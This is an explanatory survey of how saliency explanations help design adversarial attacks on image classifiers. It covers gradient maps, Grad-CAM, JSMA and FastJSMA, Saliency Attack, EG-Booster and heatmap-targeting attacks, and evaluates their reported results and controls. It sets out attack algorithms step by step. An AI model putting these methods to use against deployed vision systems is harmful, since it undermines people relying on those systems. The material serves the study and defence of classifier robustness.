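# Using saliency explanations to design attacks on image classifiers

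## Image classifiers, saliency maps and what an attacker wants

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "hummingbird", "fireboat" or "tiger cat". Much of the research on attacking classifiers uses models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. These models are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read their rules for telling a hummingbird from a bee directly from those weights. Saliency explanations partly address this problem by estimating which parts of an image, or which features inside the network, a classifier relied on for a particular output. Researchers built them for debugging and for judging when to trust a model. Someone who wants the model to fail can also use them to choose which pixels to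 alter, where to stick a printed patch, or what object to add to the scene.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. In the usual format, each pixel of a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore consists of 150,528 numbers.

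The numbers pass through a series of layers. In each layer, units called neurons combine the outputs of the previous layer, and the value a neuron produces is its activation. Most of the older results in this field use convolutional networks, which apply the same neurons to every patch of the image, so each neuron produces a small grid of activations called a channel or feature map. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes what the layers of InceptionV1, which won ImageNet's classification contest in 2014, respond to. The early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, the middle layers to things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the final layers to combinations much closer to the classes.

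The last step turns the final features into one score per class. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the $j$-th feature of image $x$, the score for class $c$ is

$$z_c(x)=\sum_j w_{cj}\,\phi_j(x)+b_c .$$

This raw score is the logit. The softmax function then converts all the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and these serve as probabilities:

$$P_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} .$$

The probability of "hummingbird" can rise because its own logit went up or because the other logits went down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this as the reason for using logits to study one class on its own. An attacker can use either change, since only the order of the classes matters for the final label.

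The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list of rates, one for each of the 150,528 numbers in the input. Each rate, $\partial z_c/\partial x_i$, is the change in the logit per unit of change in that number, for very small changes. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, by the same procedure that training uses, except that the image varies instead of the weights.

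### Gradient maps, activation times gradient and Grad-CAM

The plainest saliency map is the gradient itself. Simonyan and his co-authors took, for each pixel, the largest absolute rate among its three colour values:

$$M_{i}=\max_{\text{colour}}\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{i,\text{colour}}}\right| .$$

Simonyan and colleagues justified their saliency map by noting that, close enough to a given point, any smooth function looks like a weighted sum, with the gradient supplying the weights. They also described the map as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most, which is most of what an attacker needs to know. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, but this held only loosely. When they used their maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest, their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner, who unlike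 them had trained on the objects' locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The map also takes the absolute value of the gradient, which removes its sign, so an attacker has to restore the sign to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel.

A second family of maps multiplies the rate by how strongly the feature is present. For a position $p$ in some hidden layer, with activations $h_p$, the attribution to class $c$ is

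$$h_p\cdot\nabla_{h_p} z_c .$$

The formula multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that activation. A neuron that is inactive on this image therefore gets an attribution of zero, even if it would strongly affect the logit if it fired. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses this formula to estimate which classes a group of activations supports. The estimate is straightforward at the network's last feature layer, because the logit is a weighted sum of the activations there. At earlier layers, it is a linear approximation of the effect of all the later layers. The same product computed at the pixels is called "gradient times input".

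Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. The reasoning is that this layer holds the most class-like features that still have a position in the image. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. The method averages the gradient over each channel to get one weight per channel, adds the channels together with those weights, and sets every negative result to zero:

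$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because those values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes also highlighted other objects. For the networks they used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Stretching this grid over a 224 by 224 pixel image makes each cell cover 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can locate a cat but is too coarse to pick out its stripes.

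The averaging can remove important channels from the map. Suppose a channel raises the logit where it fires on the left of the image and lowers it at the same rate on the right. Its average gradient is zero, so the channel drops out of the map even though it matters in both places. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, list this among Grad-CAM's known failures and point to HiResCAM, a variant that skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

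A Grad-CAM map is computed for one class, which need not be the class the classifier chose. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the dog and the cat, so a heatmap can highlight the right object even when the classifier's answer is wrong.

All three methods require access to the network's internals, but occlusion does not. It covers a patch of the image, runs the classifier again, and records how much the score falls. This is slow because every patch requires another run, but it works on a model that one can only query.

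### One image or the whole model

Each of these maps explains one output on one image. An attacker who wants to know what sort of object would push photographs in general towards "fireboat" needs an explanation of what the model has learned across many images. Simonyan and colleagues described an early method for this in the same paper as their gradient maps. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to make a class's logit as high as possible, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The result shows what the network has learned to associate with the class. Feature visualisation does the same for a neuron or a combination of neurons. An activation atlas extends this by sampling activations from a million images, grouping similar ones and synthesising a picture for each group.

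People can also use maps of single images to form a general claim about a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 relevant results of an image search for each. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so hairstyle predicted the label fairly well. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The maps suggested that the network was relying on gender, and the rise in accuracy is the reason to believe it.

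### Sensitivity and contribution

Gradient maps measure how sensitive the score is to a change in each pixel, while gradient times input measures how much each pixel contributes to the current score. The two can differ greatly, even in a classifier simple enough to check by hand.

Take an image of four grey pixels with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier whose "hummingbird" logit is the weighted sum

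$$z = 2x_1-6x_2+1x_3+4x_4 .$$

The image is $x=(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, which gives a hummingbird logit of $1.8-0.6+0.5+0.8=2.5$. The only other class, "bee", has a constant logit of 1.5, so the classifier predicts "hummingbird" with a probability of 73%. The last two columns of the table show the hummingbird logit after two different attacks on a single pixel. A logit below 1.5 changes the prediction to "bee".

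| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Gradient times input | Logit after a change of 0.2 in the worse direction | Logit after blacking the pixel out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | **0.7** |
| 2 | 0.1 | −6 | −0.6 | **1.3** | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

An attacker who can change one pixel by 0.2 should brighten pixel 2, which has the largest gradient. The same size of change to any other pixel wouldn't flip the answer. Blacking out pixel 2 instead raises the classifier's confidence in "hummingbird", because the pixel was lowering that class's logit. An attacker who can black out one pixel should choose pixel 1, which has the largest contribution but only the third-largest gradient. If the attacker can change every pixel, 0.08 each is enough to flip the answer, because moving all four in the directions that lower the logit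 reduces it by $0.08\times(2+6+1+4)=1.04$. A real image has 150,528 values to change, so each change can be far smaller.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution. The first returns 1.05 times the stake and the second returns ten times, so the next dollar should go to the second. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the final $115,000. Ancona and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is the right quantity for adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that cause an error, and contribution is the right one for the effect of a feature's presence.

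*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, any attribution method meeting a few standard conditions must reduce to gradient times input. One of these conditions is that the attributions add up to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient times input adds up to the output only in the linear case, and that the gradient can be near zero for a feature that matters a great deal, because the score has levelled off and weakening the feature slightly would barely change it. Gradients and gradient times input also disagree in trained models. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compares attributions in a model that relates brain scans to behaviour. It reports correlations of at least 0.96 between gradient times input and integrated gradients, a method that averages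 the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Raw gradients had near-zero or slightly negative correlations with both, as low as −0.35.

Neither gradients nor measures of contribution are well suited to attacks that paste in an object or cover a region with a patch. These changes are large, so a gradient taken at the original image may no longer describe the network's behaviour. An object that is not yet in the picture also has no contribution to measure.

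### The attacker's goals and access

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies the attacks discussed here as evasion attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker changes the input to a trained model but not its weights or training data. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, allow 10 rounds of optimisation for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

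In the classic form of the problem, the attacker also has to keep the change small. Given an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximises the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on $y$, without changing any colour value by more than a limit $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 16 out of 255. Attacks that use patches or pasted objects can change the image as visibly as the attacker likes, but only within one region.

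The attacker's access to the model determines which explanations they can compute. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, Grad-CAM maps and any other explanation. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. Some black-box attackers can send images to the model and see the scores, which is enough to compute occlusion maps, while others see only the label. Still others never query the victim model. They build the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and the attack works only if the victim model makes the same mistake.

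Researchers disagree about which of these settings is most worrying. Wang and colleagues emphasize surrogate attacks, because the attacker never has to query the target model. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) treats query-based attacks as the most realistic, especially those that see only the predicted label.

Surrogates are convenient, but attacks built on them transfer unreliably to other models. Wang and colleagues built untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. A basic method that follows the gradient step by step fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of 1,000 images. The same altered images fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer with a very different design, 7.5% of the time. GRA, one of the stronger methods in the comparison, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on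 ViT. An attack counts as successful whenever the model's answer differs from the true label, even if the model would have misclassified the original image, so the lowest figures may reflect little or no effect of the attack. A saliency map taken from a surrogate carries a similar risk, since the victim may rely on other parts of the image.

### Spurious and harmful spurious features

An attacker can exploit some weaknesses without optimisation. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's training images for the hummingbird class, and part of one in another 15%. A feeder is not part of a hummingbird, and many feeders have no hummingbird near them. If a classifier uses the feeder as evidence for "hummingbird", the feeder is a spurious feature of that class. This may do no harm, and people also use context when a bird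 is hard to see.

A spurious feature is harmful when it can trigger the class without the class object present. Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder by splitting the hummingbird class's logit into components, then tested it on web photographs that showed a feeder but no hummingbird. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled these photographs "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

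A spurious feature raises the logit of a class to which it does not belong. It is harmful if it can raise that logit above all the others without the object present. A bright spot on the feeder in a heatmap is consistent with either a harmful or a harmless spurious feature. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) distinguishes local sensitivity and internal activation from sufficient evidence. Showing the classifier a feeder by itself tests whether the feeder is sufficient.

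### Three decisions for the attacker

An explanation can help an attacker decide which pixels to change, where to place something such as a patch, and what to place there. For small changes, the choice of pixels depends on sensitivity, so the signed gradient is the natural guide. A heatmap can suggest where to place a patch. The attacker can cover the region that contributes most to the right answer, or look for a place where new evidence would have more effect. A map of the original photograph is little help in choosing what to add, because the useful object is usually not in the photograph yet. The attacker therefore has to turn to explanations of the whole model, or to a known spurious feature such as the feeder.

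## Using saliency to choose which pixels to change

An attacker who may change only a few pixels can use the classifier's derivatives to rank them. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used such a ranking to build a white-box, targeted attack that later papers call the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). An ordinary gradient map scores a pixel by its effect on one class's score. JSMA also counts the pixel's effect on the scores of all the other classes, because the target class must end up with the highest score.

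### JSMA step by step

Write $F_j(x)$ for the classifier's output for class $j$, and $t$ for the target class. The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$, one for each pair of a class and a pixel. With ten classes and 784 pixels it has 7,840 entries. JSMA runs in a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Give each pixel the score
$$S(x,t)[i]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}<0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}>0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$
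3. Brighten the pixel with the highest score by a fixed amount.
4. Stop if the classifier now gives the target class, or if the number of changed pixels has reached a limit. Otherwise go back to step 1.

A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. An attacker who wants to darken pixels instead uses the same formula with both sign conditions reversed.

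Suppose a classifier labels images as "1", "7" or "9", and gives one image the logits 6.5, 1.0 and 2.0, respectively. The attacker wants it to be classified as "7" and can turn any of four black pixels white, changing their values from 0 to 1. The logits are weighted sums of the pixels, so their derivatives stay the same as the pixels change.

| Pixel | Derivative of "7" (target) | Derivative of "1" | Derivative of "9" | Sum for "1" and "9" | JSMA score | Derivative of the probability of "7" |
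|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −4 | **8** | 0.020 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.012 |

Pixel 1 raises the logit of "7" the most, but it scores zero because it raises the logits of the other two digits by even more combined. Pixel 3 has the highest score. Turning it white changes the logits of "1", "7" and "9" to 3.5, 3.0 and 1.0, so the classifier still answers "1". In the next round, the attacker turns pixel 2 white, which changes the logits to 1.5, 6.0 and 2.0, and the classifier answers "7".

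The score is a rule of thumb and doesn't directly measure progress. To succeed, the attacker must close the gap between "7" and "1". Changing pixel 2 narrows that gap by 5, as much as changing pixel 3 does, even though pixel 2 has less than half of pixel 3's score. Changing pixel 4 would narrow the gap by 3, but the rule excludes it because the change also slightly lowers the target.

Papernot and colleagues found in their experiments that very few single pixels met both sign conditions, so they scored pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and derivatives that sum to 0.1 for the other classes, while a second pixel has values of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their combined values of 4.5 and −5.9 do, giving the pair a score of 26.55.

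### Logits or probabilities

The formula behaves differently if $F$ stands for probabilities. Probabilities always add up to one, so when a pixel changes, whatever the target gains the other classes lose:

$$\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial P_j}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad S(x,t)[i]=\left(\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}\ \text{ if } \frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x_i}>0,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

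The two sign conditions become one. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the attack picks the pixel with the largest derivative of the target class's probability, and the other classes don't separately affect the choice.

In the last column of the table, all four pixels now qualify, and pixels 2 and 3 are almost level. At the start "1" has a probability of 98.5%, so the derivative of the probability of "7" mostly reflects how fast changing a pixel closes the gap between those two digits. In this example the probabilities arguably give the better ranking, but Papernot and colleagues got better results from the logits, the ten values just before the softmax. They attributed the difference to the extreme derivatives that the softmax step produces.

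### The original test on handwritten digits

The original test, from 2015, used an easy problem, classifying 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with LeNet, an early convolutional network. Papernot and colleagues tried to turn each of 30,000 digits into all nine other digits, making 270,000 attacks. They whitened two pixels per round and could change at most 14.5% of the image. An attack succeeded only if LeNet gave the chosen digit, which happened 97.10% of the time. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, and took less than a second each. Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

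Changing even a few pixels can be visible, because each changed pixel becomes fully white. Papernot and colleagues showed digits to 349 people recruited online, who correctly read 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The test measured whether people could still read the digit, not whether they noticed white specks around it.

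The map also helped predict which attacks would be hard. A target class tended to be easier to reach when more pixels had a score above zero in the first round. The researchers ran no control with randomly chosen pixels, so the 97% success rate shows that the ranking is good enough to fool LeNet, but not how much of the success is due to the ranking.

### FastJSMA and a random control

JSMA's cost grows quickly with the size of the image. A digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion, and the Jacobian needs derivatives for every class. Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision, replaced the full Jacobian with two gradients. The suppression gradient $g^-$ points towards a lower score for the current class. The excitation gradient $g^+$ points towards higher scores for the rest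 as well. After scaling each by its average size, the method adds them, with the suppression gradient multiplied by the number of classes $N$:

$$G=\frac{g^+}{\operatorname{mean}|g^+|}+N\cdot\frac{g^-}{\operatorname{mean}|g^-|}.$$

FastJSMA discards pixels with small values of $G$ and changes the others one at a time, in descending order. The attack is untargeted, but like a targeted attack, it aims at specific wrong classes. It steers the suppression gradient towards each of the roughly $\sqrt N$ most likely ones in turn until an attempt succeeds.

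Gao and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, using ImageNet and two sets of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Each attack could change 8 pixels of a CIFAR image (0.78%) or 196 pixels of an ImageNet photograph (0.39%), although the paper gives 0.78% for both. The table shows the percentage of all tested images on which the attack changed the classifier's answer and the average time per image in microseconds. WJSMA is a variant of JSMA that weights the derivatives by the class probabilities.

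| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% (3 µs) | 15.31% (3 µs) | 2.97% (8 µs) |
| JSMA, untargeted | 43.79% (11,769 µs) | 43.87% (61,166 µs) | out of memory |
| WJSMA | 51.56% (8,641 µs) | 49.78% (51,065 µs) | out of memory |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% (339 µs) | 45.30% (751 µs) | 54.89% (7,908 µs) |

FastJSMA succeeds as often as JSMA and runs 35 to 81 times as fast. WJSMA succeeds more often than FastJSMA on both CIFAR datasets and changes the image less in total. Both of FastJSMA's gradients contribute to its success. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 35.75% with the suppression gradient alone and 30.66% with the excitation gradient alone. The full method reached 69.5% when it could change 50 pixels instead of 8.

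The large gap between FastJSMA and random pixels is a poor measure of how much the ranking helps. An attacker can use the gradient to decide both where to make a change and in which direction. Gao and colleagues describe the control only as changing randomly selected pixels, so it may have lacked both kinds of information. It took 3 microseconds per image, so it also can't have done much checking of whether a changed pixel had helped. A fair baseline for a saliency map would choose pixels at random and keep the changes that work.

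### Guided search against blind search

Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, swaps randomly chosen pixels in and out of the set it has changed, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026), a study of attacks that change only a few pixels, compares Sparse-RS with sPGD, a white-box attack that uses the gradient to choose both the pixels and their colours and accepts every step.

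Neither sPGD nor Sparse-RS, a blind search, was the stronger attack on every model. Of twelve CIFAR-10 models, sPGD was stronger on five and Sparse-RS on seven. On XCiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, sPGD failed on 30.5% of images and Sparse-RS on 40.3% when each could change 50 pixels. On CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand sPGD, sPGD failed on 75–84% of images and Sparse-RS on only 35–61%.

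The reason lies in the size of the change. A derivative describes very small changes, and an attacker with only a few pixels moves each of them as far as it will go. Let $m$ be the margin, the logit of the true class minus that of its closest rival, so that the attack succeeds when $m$ falls below zero. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin at pixel $i$, $v$ the change to that pixel and $C$ the number of colour channels, then

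$$|\Delta m-\langle g_i,v\rangle|\le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i C,$$

where $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient itself changes as the pixel moves. In a linear classifier $\lambda_i$ is zero, which is why the three-digit example gave no trouble. In a trained network the error can be larger than the predicted effect.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how often this happens by changing single pixels in the middle of an attack and comparing the result with the prediction. On ImageNet models, the gradient's ranking of which pixel to add had a rank correlation of only 0.06–0.12 with the true benefit. On two convolutional networks trained for robustness, the top-ranked 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07–0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02–0.05.

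The gradient was more useful for other parts of the attack. Multiplying the gradient by the change already made to a pixel gives an estimate of how much that pixel is contributing, much as gradient times input does for an ordinary image. On the same models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.43–0.65 with the true loss from undoing the change, so it is a decent guide to which pixels to restore. The sign of the gradient also helps to choose a colour. It indicates one of a pixel's eight extreme colours, and that colour was the best of the eight in 15–23% of cases on ImageNet and 26–36% on nine of the CIFAR-10 models, compared with 12.5% by chance.

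The paper combines these findings in an attack called GRS. It samples new pixels loosely according to the gradient's ranking and drops old ones more strictly according to their estimated contribution. It sets colours using the gradient's sign and keeps a change only if the true loss improves. Until now, researchers have measured robustness to such attacks with an ensemble of two sPGD variants and Sparse-RS. GRS matched or beat the best member of that ensemble in 17 of 18 settings, using less than half the ensemble's maximum compute.

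Two variations on GRS show that it depends more on checking each change than on the saliency ranking. When it accepted every change without checking, its failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. When it picked the pixels to add at random instead of by the gradient's ranking, its success rate fell by 1.4 points on one of the two models used for tuning and 0.2 on the other. The second comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the saliency ranking, which was small. JSMA recomputes its saliency map in every round but never undoes a change that turned out badly.

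### Confining small changes to a region

In attacks that may alter many pixels slightly, a heatmap can instead serve as a mask that keeps the unimportant parts of the image unchanged. Without a mask, the usual attacks of this kind change the whole image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value once, by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many smaller steps.

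In *DDSA*, Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026) made such a mask with integrated gradients and ran both attacks on ResNet-18 inside it. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 60 steps succeeded on 99.87% of images when it could change every pixel and on 98.64% when it was confined to the top 40%. FGSM's success rate fell from 84.36% to 76.06%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, PGD's fell from 89.11% to 83.11%. The mask therefore reduces the altered area but makes the attacks somewhat less successful. It doesn't save computation, because the attack still computes the gradient for the whole image and then discards part of it. The reported time savings of 80–97% come from another part of the system, which skips unimportant images in a stream.

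Hu and colleagues compared their mask with the same number of random pixels, and the classifier's loss was higher with their mask at every size. They reported this comparison only as loss, not as success rates. They could also have used a more demanding control, a mask of the pixels with the largest absolute gradients, which the attack had already computed. If every pixel in a mask moves by $\epsilon$, then to a first approximation the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients inside it, so this mask would raise the loss most for a given number of pixels. Integrated gradients estimate contribution, whereas Ancona and colleagues argued that small perturbations call for a measure of sensitivity.

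A saliency map that looks right to a person can leave out the pixels that an attacker has most room to change. In *DI-AA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) altered pixels in order of their relevance according to deep Taylor decomposition, a method that passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They preferred it to integrated gradients partly because its map of a handwritten "2" stays on the digit, and they reasoned that the background should not contribute to the answer. But JSMA fools LeNet by whitening pixels that are not yet white, many of them in the black background. Gradient times input would miss those background pixels, because it gives every black pixel a contribution of exactly zero.

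### Saliency Attack

A black-box attacker can't compute any of these maps, so *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a separate network that outlines the most eye-catching object in a photograph. This network needs only the image. "Salient" here means prominent to a viewer, so the outline doesn't explain the classifier under attack. The method assumes that the classifier mostly relies on the same object.

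The attack, which has access to the victim's scores, divides the photograph into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and ignores everything outside the outlined object. It tests adding and subtracting 5% of the full brightness range in each block to find which change brings the classifier closest to an error. It then splits the best block into smaller ones, tests reversing the change in each, and keeps splitting for as long as this helps, down to single pixels. When further changes to a block don't help, it goes back to the next best one. If the whole search fails, it starts again with smaller blocks.

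Dai and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network, with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared Saliency Attack with four unguided black-box attacks. Two of these, Square Attack and Parsimonious Attack, alter nearly the whole image, and Dai and colleagues also ran both inside the outlined object. To measure visibility they used "most apparent distortion" (MAD), a score designed to agree with human judgements, and treated values up to 30 as basically imperceptible. These are the results with at most 10,000 queries per image, a query being one run of the victim:

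| Attack | Any wrong answer | Pixels changed | MAD | Wrong answer with MAD up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 100% | 53.0 | 14.8% |
| Parsimonious, object only | 96.0% | 35.5% | 45.4 | 12.6% |
| Square | 99.6% | 99.0% | 57.7 | 2.4% |
| Square, object only | 96.0% | 34.3% | 38.7 | 22.8% |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 3.4% | 12.6 | 85.8% |

The guided attack has the lowest success rate by the ordinary measure, but its changes are by far the most likely to go unseen. Boundary Attack and TVDBA, the other two unguided attacks, reached 30.2% and 23.7% by the measure in the last column. The object's outline explains only a small part of the guided attack's advantage, because most of the fall from 99% of the pixels changed to 4% comes from the block search, which changes as little as it can. When Dai and colleagues ran this search on 1,000 photographs without any outline, it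 fooled the classifier on 95.5% of them, changing 4.2% of the pixels and using 2,563 queries on average. With the outline, it fooled the classifier on 93.6%, changing 3.8% of the pixels and using 1,958 queries. The outline reduces the number of queries by about a quarter and raises the share of imperceptible successes from 79.6% to 86.2%.

When the search was confined to the background, the attack still succeeded on 78.2% of the photographs, though it needed 3,128 queries and left more visible traces. The object is a better place to make small changes, but being limited to the background hinders an attacker less than one might expect.

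### EG-Booster

Explanations can also repair an attack after the fact. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *EG-Booster*, start from an image that some other attack has already altered. They use SHAP, a method that estimates how far each pixel pushes the classifier towards or away from the true class, and they use only the sign of its estimates. Their procedure has two stages:

1. For every pixel that SHAP marks as counting against the true class, restore the original value. If the first attack had fooled the classifier and this restoration undoes the error, put the altered value back.
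2. If the classifier still gives the right answer, go through the pixels that count towards the true class and add small random changes, within the same overall limit, until the answer flips.

The benefit depends heavily on how weak the first attack was. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, where each pixel could change by at most 0.3 of the brightness range, EG-Booster raised the success rate of the one-step gradient method from 28.20% to 89.71%, and that of PGD from 55.09% to 88.69%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, already succeeded 99.14% of the time, and EG-Booster raised this to 99.72%. The average gain over six attacks was about 6 percentage points on a CIFAR-10 network and about 5 on a network trained to resist attacks.

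Even these gains are hard to credit to the explanation, because Stage 2 gives the attack many more tries at the classifier, and Amich and Eshete had no control that changed randomly chosen pixels with the same number of tries. Some of the attacks also seem to have barely worked before Stage 2. HopSkipJump, a black-box method that sees only the predicted label, started with a 14.04% success rate on the CIFAR-10 network. Amich and Eshete computed success over the whole test set, and the network misclassifies 13.59% of those images when they are unaltered.

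The sign rule can also remove useful changes. In the four-pixel hummingbird example, pixel 2 counted against "hummingbird" but was still the best one to change, because brightening it made it count against the class even more. EG-Booster would mark any change to such a pixel for removal. The check in stage 1 protects the changes that matter, but only when the first attack has succeeded. Amich and Eshete argue that the removals make room for better changes elsewhere. That is true if the limit applies to the total change, but if it applies to each pixel separately, restoring one pixel doesn't allow a larger change to another.

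The reduction in altered pixels is the more convincing result. On the CIFAR-10 network, EG-Booster cut their number by 36–52% on average without losing any successful attacks. But it took 27 seconds per image on that network and 82 seconds on the larger, defended one.

### Attack on Attention

An attack can also target the heatmap itself. Chen, He and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* that networks of different designs produce similar heatmaps for the same photograph. If the networks rely on similar evidence, an image that disturbs the heatmap of a surrogate model might fool other models too.

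Let $h(x,y)$ be the heatmap of image $x$ for class $y$. Chen and colleagues computed it with SGLRP, which passes a class's score back through the layers to the pixels and sets it against the evidence for other classes. Since the heatmap is itself a function of the pixels, software can compute how to change the pixels so as to weaken it. Simply shrinking the heatmap of the true class was one option. A better one was to shrink it relative to the heatmap of the runner-up class:

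$$L_{\log}(x)=\log\|h(x,y_{\text{true}})\|_1-\log\|h(x,y_{\text{second}})\|_1 .$$

The final attack minimises this quantity while raising the ordinary classification loss that PGD uses. It takes about ten small steps, never moves a colour value by more than 25.5 out of 255, and stops once the typical change per value exceeds 7.

The surrogate was ResNet-50. Over 1,000 photographs, leaving out those that the victim already got wrong, the altered images caused errors in seven other networks at these rates:

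| Victim | PGD | Shrinking the true class's heatmap | Heatmap ratio | Ratio plus ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 67.8% | 66.8% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| VGG19 | 54.2% | 57.2% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.8% | 54.8% | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Inception v3 | 38.7% | 43.9% | 50.1% | 53.3% |
| Xception | 37.4% | 40.9% | 48.0% | 50.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 35.6% | 41.6% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
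| NASNet-Large | 28.4% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 41.0% |

The new attack succeeds more often than PGD only on models that the attacker can't inspect. On ResNet-50, which the attacker can inspect, both attacks succeed about 100% of the time. The new attack's images are no less visibly altered, because all the attacks stop at the same amount of change. On the models that the attacker can't inspect, shrinking the heatmap alone adds at most 8 percentage points to PGD's success rate, and nothing on DenseNet-121, while the full method adds 11 to 17 points.

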